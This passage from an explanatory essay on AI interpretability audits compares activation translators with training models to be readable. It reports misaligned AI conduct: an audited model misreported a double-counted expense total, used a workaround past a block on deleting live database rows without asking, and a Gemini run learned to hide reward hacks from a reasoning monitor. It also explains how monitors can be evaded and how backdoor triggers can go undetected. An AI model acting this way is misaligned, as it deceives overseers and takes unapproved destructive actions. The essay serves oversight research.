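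For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic automated most of the process, as it had for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Monitoring systems flagged transcripts with worrying behaviour. An investigator built on Claude then read the NLA's descriptions for each transcript and looked for internal states that contradicted the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. Claude grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed the result. The activations came from an earlier version of Opus 5 than the one Anthropic released.

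The most common themes included unmentioned graders, awareness that an action was destructive or outside the task, suspicion of manipulation, and awareness of making up facts. In one example, a model checking expenses noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without any note.

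The transcript shows that the model broke its stated plan, but not why. If the model had forgotten the note, the report would have been the same. Anthropic describes human review of these findings, but no experiment that altered the supposed thoughts about a grader to see whether the model would then include the note.

Another example is harder to interpret. The model tried to delete rows from a live database, and a policy blocked it. It considered using a workaround or handing the operation back to the user, then used the workaround without asking. Just before it did so, the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had already approved, although nobody had. Anthropic classifies this as fabricated consent, but NLA descriptions often contain false details about the text, so the verbalizer, rather than the model, may have made up the approval. Removing the approval from the description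 and steering the model with the difference would help to test this. If the model was relying on an imagined approval, it should become more likely to stop and ask.

Anthropic is more cautious about a third group of descriptions, which used the word "self-preservation" when the model was writing notes for its future sessions. These descriptions were in the third person, like a label for a kind of document, and did not express a wish to survive. Anthropic doesn't consider them concerning in themselves.

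These themes don't show how common a behaviour is, because the investigator read only flagged transcripts and was told to look for discrepancies. A useful control would give the investigator the descriptions from one transcript with the text of another. If it still reported hidden motives, it would be supplying them itself.

Claude also fills nearly every role in this process, as the model under examination, the starting point for the verbalizer, the investigator and the system that summarises the findings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier audit, warns that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the audit underestimated the model's awareness of being tested. Even awareness that a model voices can be hard to measure. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on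 the same system card, Anthropic found that the model voiced more suspicion than its recent predecessors, although data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite.

### Why demand for these tools is growing

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly pursued a complete account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

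Auditors need translators partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. However, translators have the least independent support on questions about motives.

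Evidence from other organisations mostly concerns related methods. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Opus 5 relied on the model's behaviour, its written reasoning and its answers to direct questions, and the essay from Google DeepMind's team discusses steering. Most of the published evidence on free-text translators in release audits therefore comes from one company reporting on its own models.

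### Rules for reading descriptions, and what they miss

In its audits, Anthropic reads descriptions for their themes and gives a specific claim more weight when it recurs at several tokens. Its checks against input text support both practices. Anthropic also tries to corroborate a finding by another method before fully trusting it.

A claim may still recur only because the verbalizer tends to produce it. In the secret-word experiments, one NLA produced the word "book" for nearly every model, whatever the model's secret was. An auditor should therefore also check how often the same claim appears where it shouldn't, as the researchers did when they counted references to other languages in the Russian case.

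Confirming claims by another method worked well for the faulty training data and the stored answer. Šekrst and Geld object that no such confirmation is available for claims about hidden objectives and unspoken suspicions, where auditors need it most. They are right that no single experiment can certify such a claim, but auditors can still derive predictions from it that might turn out wrong. For example, if Opus suspects a test, steering it away from suspicion should change its behaviour.

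They propose three conditions for using a description as evidence:

- The check must be able to prove the description wrong, and the verbalizer's training must not have been able to adapt to it.
- The audit report should list what identifies a state separately from claims about its purpose, because a good reconstruction supports only the former.
- The required evidence should increase with the cost of a mistake. An unchecked description may be enough to decide where to look next, but a claim about a model's purpose should pass an intervention before it enters an audit's findings.

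By the last condition, the thoughts about a grader in the Opus 5 example would appear in the system card as a hypothesis.

These rules can be applied to only part of a model's activity because translation takes so much compute. Translating every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and longer transcripts are common in audits of production models. Translating everything a model does during training is infeasible, though linear probes and sparse autoencoders might take little enough compute to cover it.

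Auditors save money by sampling tokens, averaging neighbouring activations or translating only flagged transcripts. Sampling and averaging can miss a representation that appears at only a few tokens. Translating only flagged transcripts has a more serious weakness, because it skips any misbehaviour that the cheaper monitors miss, and catching such misbehaviour is the main reason to have a translator.

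### Why a clean description doesn't clear a model

An NLA may also read the wrong layer, or the information may be in a form it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations. The researchers don't know how often this happens.

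A rough calculation shows how little a clean result can mean. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. In Anthropic's auditing game, auditors with an NLA but no training data found the objective at most 15% of the time. If the auditor's tool is equally good and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit is

0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%.

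The audit lowered the auditor's estimate by less than 1.5 percentage points. Repeating it would lower the estimate further only if each attempt had a new chance of finding the objective. If the NLA reads a layer where the objective doesn't appear, every repetition will miss it for the same reason and add no evidence to the first audit.

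## Training the model to be readable instead

Conformity training builds human concepts into a model so there is less to translate later. Some recent attempts improved the model, while others need 14 times the usual compute. In several of them, an internal state labeled with a human concept also carried other information.

### Deciding from named concepts alone

A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, decides in two steps:

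c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c).

The first part of the network, φ, turns the input x into a list c with one score for each human concept. The second part, ψ, receives only these scores and produces the answer y. Training needs correct labels for both the concepts and the answers, and penalises wrong predictions of either. In the original version, ψ multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each concept contributed.

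According to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, this approach is appealing because everything the model needs for its answer has to pass through the concepts. An explanation in terms of those concepts therefore can't be made up afterwards. A user can also correct a wrong concept score and see the answer change.

This promise fails if a score carries more than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the keepers at the animal sanctuary rebuild their network as a bottleneck model with two concepts, "dog" and "wolf". The network still has to decide which animals can sleep outdoors, and species alone doesn't tell it. Training might produce these scores:

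| Animal | "Dog" score | "Wolf" score | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Outdoors |
| Greyhound | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Indoors |
| Arctic wolf | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Outdoors |
| Arabian wolf | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Indoors |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the network gets every species right. It sends an animal outdoors when the two scores add up to more than 1, and this sum depends only on the coat, not on the species. The explanation for the husky would be that "dog" contributed 0.9 and "wolf" 0.3, so a keeper would wrongly conclude that it sleeps outdoors mainly because it is a dog. If the keeper corrects the scores to exactly 1 and 0, every animal's sum becomes 1 and the network can no longer tell which animals should sleep outdoors.

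Labelled concepts don't prevent leakage, and the usual check of comparing the scores with the labels can't detect it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* says leakage breaks its rule that each variable should respond to only one concept. If the keepers shaved the husky, its "dog" score would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 although it is still a dog, which would expose the leak. But they would have to think of changing the coat, which isn't on their list of concepts.

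They could also round every score to 0 or 1 before the network makes its decision. That would stop this leak, but the network would then perform badly because the two concepts don't contain the information it needs. Leakage improves performance most when the chosen concepts fit the task poorly.

### Teaching a vision model what people find similar

Researchers can also teach a model which things people consider alike, without naming any concepts. A common method is to show people three pictures and ask for the odd one out. Given a husky, an Arctic wolf and a greyhound, most people would probably pick the wolf, while a network that sorts by coat would pick the greyhound. Training can then move the husky's activation closer to the greyhound's until the network chooses as people do.

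Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues applied this idea to large vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in November 2025. People organise what they know in levels, from "pet dog" up to "animal", and vision models often fail to capture these levels, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*. The models also do poorly with things that are related in meaning but look different, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us*. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to bring human structure into other vision models, a method they call AligNet.

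Google DeepMind (2025), which took part in the study, reports that this made the models more robust and better at generalising. So making a model's concepts more human doesn't always make it less capable. One likely reason is that most tests of vision models use human categories. The benefit might not extend to a job like the sanctuary's, where the human grouping of dogs and wolves is the wrong one.

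Similarity training alone doesn't make a model readable. It only affects the distances between activations, and rotating all the activations together leaves those distances unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine which direction represents "dog", so someone still has to find and label that direction.

### Language models with concepts built in

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, has named concepts built in. Madsen and colleagues found no list of human concepts large enough to cover such models' training text, so they made one. They extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a labelling model that annotated over a trillion tokens.

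Steerling has its concept module just before the step that scores possible output tokens. An ordinary model scores a token y as h·W_y, where h is the final activation and W_y is a list of numbers that belongs to the token. In Steerling, h is a sum of concept directions eᵢ, each with a strength cᵢ, plus a remainder r for whatever the named concepts miss. The score therefore splits up exactly:

h·W_y = c₁(e₁·W_y) + c₂(e₂·W_y) + … + r·W_y.

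If "cold climates" adds 3 to the score of the word "sled", "dogs" adds 2 and the remainder adds 1, the total is 6, with no approximation. A developer can also weaken a concept and know exactly how this changes the score at that step.

This explanation is faithful only to the last step of the computation. The layers before the concept module are an ordinary transformer, so the sum doesn't show why the model treated cold climates as relevant. A variable can also carry information that its label doesn't describe, as in the researchers' example of a "sports" variable that carries information about gender. Information that passes through the remainder has no label.

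To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of training compute. They report a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through them. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This shows that the model is usable, but the smaller pairs are better evidence of the module's effect, because Steerling and the open models also differed in compute.

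Two other designs from 2026 restrict the form of a model's internal states and leave the vocabulary open. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) put a bottleneck before every MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The bottleneck keeps a few directions from a very large dictionary, and the MLP receives only those. By contrast, a model might not use the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds.

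Storing such a dictionary at every layer would normally take too much memory. Mack and colleagues instead calculate each direction as needed from its number in the dictionary. Their method guarantees that any two directions overlap by at most 2/√d + 1/d, where d is the length of the activation. For their larger model, d is 2,048, so the overlap is at most about 0.045, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

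This model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. An ordinary model reached about the same loss after 3 billion. Including the extra computation per token, the researchers estimate that their design takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an equally capable ordinary model. They cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for models in which most of the weights are zero. Their model did at least as well as an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder on several tests, including steering and fine-grained interventions. People or language models still have to label the directions after training, which has all the problems of labelling from example texts.

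In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) builds layers out of simple logical operations. Each unit compares two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and computes either "A and B", as A·B, or "A and not B", as A·(1 − B). If A detects a thick coat at 0.9 and B detects a dog at 0.1, the "A and not B" unit gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, which suggests a thick-coated animal that isn't a dog. The model performed as well as a conventional one. After training, 78% of the detectors gave clear yes-or-no signals that varied with the input, but the units' outputs matched a category of words only about half the time, so a model can have clear internal signals that people can't name.

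### Keeping chosen facts easy to read

Dingeto makes a much smaller demand on the model, which is that a probe can still read certain facts from its activations. The method, RECAP, arose from the audit of released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that found so few claims affecting the reconstruction. During training, RECAP attaches small linear classifiers, called heads, to one of the target model's layers. Each head tries to predict a fact chosen in advance, such as whether a particular word occurred in the recent text. Training minimises

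L = L_language + w · L_heads,

where L_language is the usual loss for predicting text, L_heads measures the heads' mistakes, and w sets how much those mistakes count. Both the heads and the model change, so the model learns to store the facts where a linear classifier can find them. The correct answers come from the text, not from anyone's opinion of what the model is thinking.

The drawback of RECAP is that it increases L_language, which is measured in nats. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of about 1.39 nats. If its loss were 0.01 nats higher, that probability would be about 24.8%, and if it were 0.2 nats higher, about 20.5%.

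In Dingeto's synthetic stories, RECAP increased the loss by 0.001 nats. New probes, not used in training, recovered the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. New NLAs trained on these models also produced descriptions with the correct facts almost every time. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The standard description included a market and a mirror instead, but the one with RECAP included the forest and the compass. Its ending was still wrong because the activation couldn't contain the right one.

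The change also made the descriptions checkable. A probe read each activation, and the test flagged a claim if the probe contradicted it with high confidence. On the ordinary model, 733 of 1,200 claims about earlier parts of the story were false, but the probe was confident enough to flag only 27. With RECAP, none of the 1,200 claims was false, and the probe could confirm them all.

The second test continued the training of Pythia-160M, one of the smaller Pythia models. The heads covered up to 512 common words. The probe score below is the chance that a new probe ranks a passage containing the word higher than a passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

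| Words covered | Treatment of rare words | Weight w | Cost in nats | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Not balanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Not balanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

"Balanced" means that the loss weighted the rare cases where a word is present as heavily as the common cases where it is absent. With 64 words, any harm to the model's performance was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the harm was clearly noticeable, but that run also gave the heads ten times as much weight, so the number of words may not explain all of it.

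Descriptions improved less than the probes. Dingeto trained new NLAs on the ordinary and the RECAP version of Pythia and checked whether the words they mentioned had occurred in the text. With RECAP, 44% to 46% of them had, compared with about 6% without it. The descriptions also mentioned 29% of the covered words that were present, up from 7%. More than half of the words mentioned were still wrong. A probe that found as many words as the verbalizer did was right about 80% of the time, so the information was in the activation but the verbalizer didn't express it accurately. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth didn't close the gap between the verbalizer and the probe.

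The probe is therefore more reliable than the verbalizer and can be used to check it. On the RECAP model, the probe caught 93% of the false claims about covered words, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. Dingeto also tested it by replacing true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score. The probe ranked the true words above the false replacements 95% of the time, whereas a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

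All of this applies only to the words chosen in advance. RECAP gave no advantage on the next 64 words in the frequency ranking, which the heads had never covered. The readability also faded when training continued without the heads. The probe score fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 after 250 steps and was almost back at the ordinary level after 2,000. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved most of the readability. Commercial models go through a lot of further training after learning from text, so their developers would have to keep using the heads throughout.

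The tests of RECAP also measured only whether claims are true of the activation. Replacing the activation at the chosen point hardly changed Pythia's behaviour, so the model may store these words in a readable form without using them there. Dingeto notes that a model could also do its real computation elsewhere and keep the monitored part of the activation readable.

### When a model only looks readable

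That possibility is the main argument against conformity training. Training rewards whatever scores well on the measure of readability, and the simplest way to score well may not make the model any easier to understand.

Oskin's detectors had this problem. To make each detector's value v clearly "present" or "absent", training penalised v(1 − v), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Its average over many inputs is

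average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the detector's average value. A useful detector that is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest has μ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A dead detector that always gives 0 has a penalty of 0 as well. The penalty can't tell them apart, and with too much pressure the detectors died, which also ruined the model's quality. Oskin fixed this by requiring every detector to vary by a minimum amount.

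Dingeto met a similar failure with 512 words. Most of these words are missing from most passages, so before the loss was balanced, the heads achieved a good training loss by nearly always predicting "absent". New probes could read no more than before. In both cases the researchers found the problem because they had a second measure that training hadn't optimised.

A case from Google in October 2026 is more worrying, because the model's behaviour got worse while becoming harder to see. It concerns the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, not its activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally also applied to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures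 from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that wasn't part of any released model.

During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. An overseer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen what looked like a great improvement. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the rise in unmentioned hacks.

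It is uncertain how far this applies to activations. A model that needs information to act can't leave it out of its activations as easily as it can leave a word out of its written reasoning. But it can store the information in a different form that a particular probe or translator doesn't detect. A developer who penalised a model whenever a probe detected thoughts about a grader would be repeating Google's accident with activations instead of written reasoning.

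RECAP rewards the model for keeping a fact readable and never punishes it for what the fact is, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. Dingeto presents this as an alternative to the usual advice never to train on a monitor. The method works because the text shows whether a word is present, which provides a correct answer to train on. There is no such answer for "the model suspects a test", so developers would have to label the cases they can judge. The heads might then learn what a person would believe, like the human simulator in the diamond vault example.

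### Costs, coverage and failures compared

| | Translation | Conformity training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the model's ability | None, though training and running a translator takes compute | From an improvement in some vision models to 8–14 times the training cost |
| Coverage | Any activation the translator can read, with uneven accuracy | Concepts that someone chose or labelled beforehand |
| Concepts nobody foresaw | It may describe them, or replace them with something familiar | They stay unlabelled or leak into a labelled concept |
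| Typical failure | A fluent claim that is false | A correct-looking label that carries something else |
| Existing models | Works on them unchanged | Needs new or further training |

The overhead figures aren't directly comparable, because the methods constrain different amounts of the network. Steerling and RECAP require named content at one place in the network, and both add little overhead. Mack and colleagues restrict every layer, which adds far more. The trade-off is probably between overhead and how much of the model becomes readable, since a low-overhead constraint leaves most of the computation as opaque as before. A leading company seems unlikely to accept a tenfold overhead for its largest model, so only the low-overhead constraints matter in practice for now.

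The stronger argument for translation is that it can cover concepts nobody would have listed before training. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Nobody would have listed AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess ideas either, and a model restricted to human concepts might never have developed them. A list of 33,000 concepts covers a lot of ordinary subject matter, but auditors often look for things that developers didn't expect.

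Conformity training has the advantage when the concept is known and the labels are reliable. A developer who needs to know whether a model has detected a medical emergency in a conversation can label thousands of examples, train heads on some of them, and test new probes on the rest to see whether the training worked. A free-text description of the same activation might not mention the emergency, and the omission would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't detected it.

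### Asking a model only to stay translatable

A compromise would let the model form its own concepts but require that a translator can express them. The most obvious way is to train the target model both to do its normal work and to reduce the difference between each activation and the version the NLA rebuilds from a description of it. Concepts that translate badly would then increase the training loss, so the model would tend to use others.

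A version of this idea backfired in Dingeto's experiments. Moving activations towards their own reconstructions destroyed information that probes could previously read, at every strength tested, although the model predicted text as well as before. The sanctuary's network shows how this can happen. Suppose the description mentions only the coat, so a healthy husky at (8, 0) and a sick one at (8, 2) are both reconstructed as (8, 1). The network can make the reconstruction perfect by moving both activations to (8, 1), but this removes the sign of illness.

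A stricter design would make the model continue from the rebuilt activation instead of the original. Anything missing from the description could not influence the answer through that layer, so if the answer depended on the illness, the description would have to convey it. Training would no longer reward discarding useful information, but a private code could still develop. Because the model, the verbalizer and the reconstructor would learn together, "thin coat" could come to mean "thick coat" for all three. Information could also bypass the description through other routes in the network, such as activations at earlier tokens.

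Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier kind of bottleneck model for generating data, which has a set of labelled concepts and an "unknown" channel for everything else. An additional loss pushes the unknown directions to be perpendicular to the labelled ones, to make the two parts carry different information. A translator could then concentrate on the unknown channel, where the unforeseen concepts should be. But the loss doesn't guarantee this separation, because values along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. If thick-coated animals are nearly always northern breeds, a "coat" direction and a "breed" direction will carry much of the same information even if they are perpendicular.

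RECAP combined with a verbalizer is the mixed design with the most evidence so far. The verbalizer can produce claims about anything, and new probes check the claims that concern the chosen facts. For a deployed model, developers could choose facts that have reliable labels and matter to an audit, such as whether a tool returned an error or a user gave permission. In the audit of Claude Opus 5, the descriptions suggested that the model believed a user had approved an action. A probe trained on real approvals and refusals could have shown whether the activation represented such an approval. It could not have checked the descriptions of an unmentioned grader unless someone had thought of graders before training and found a way to label them.
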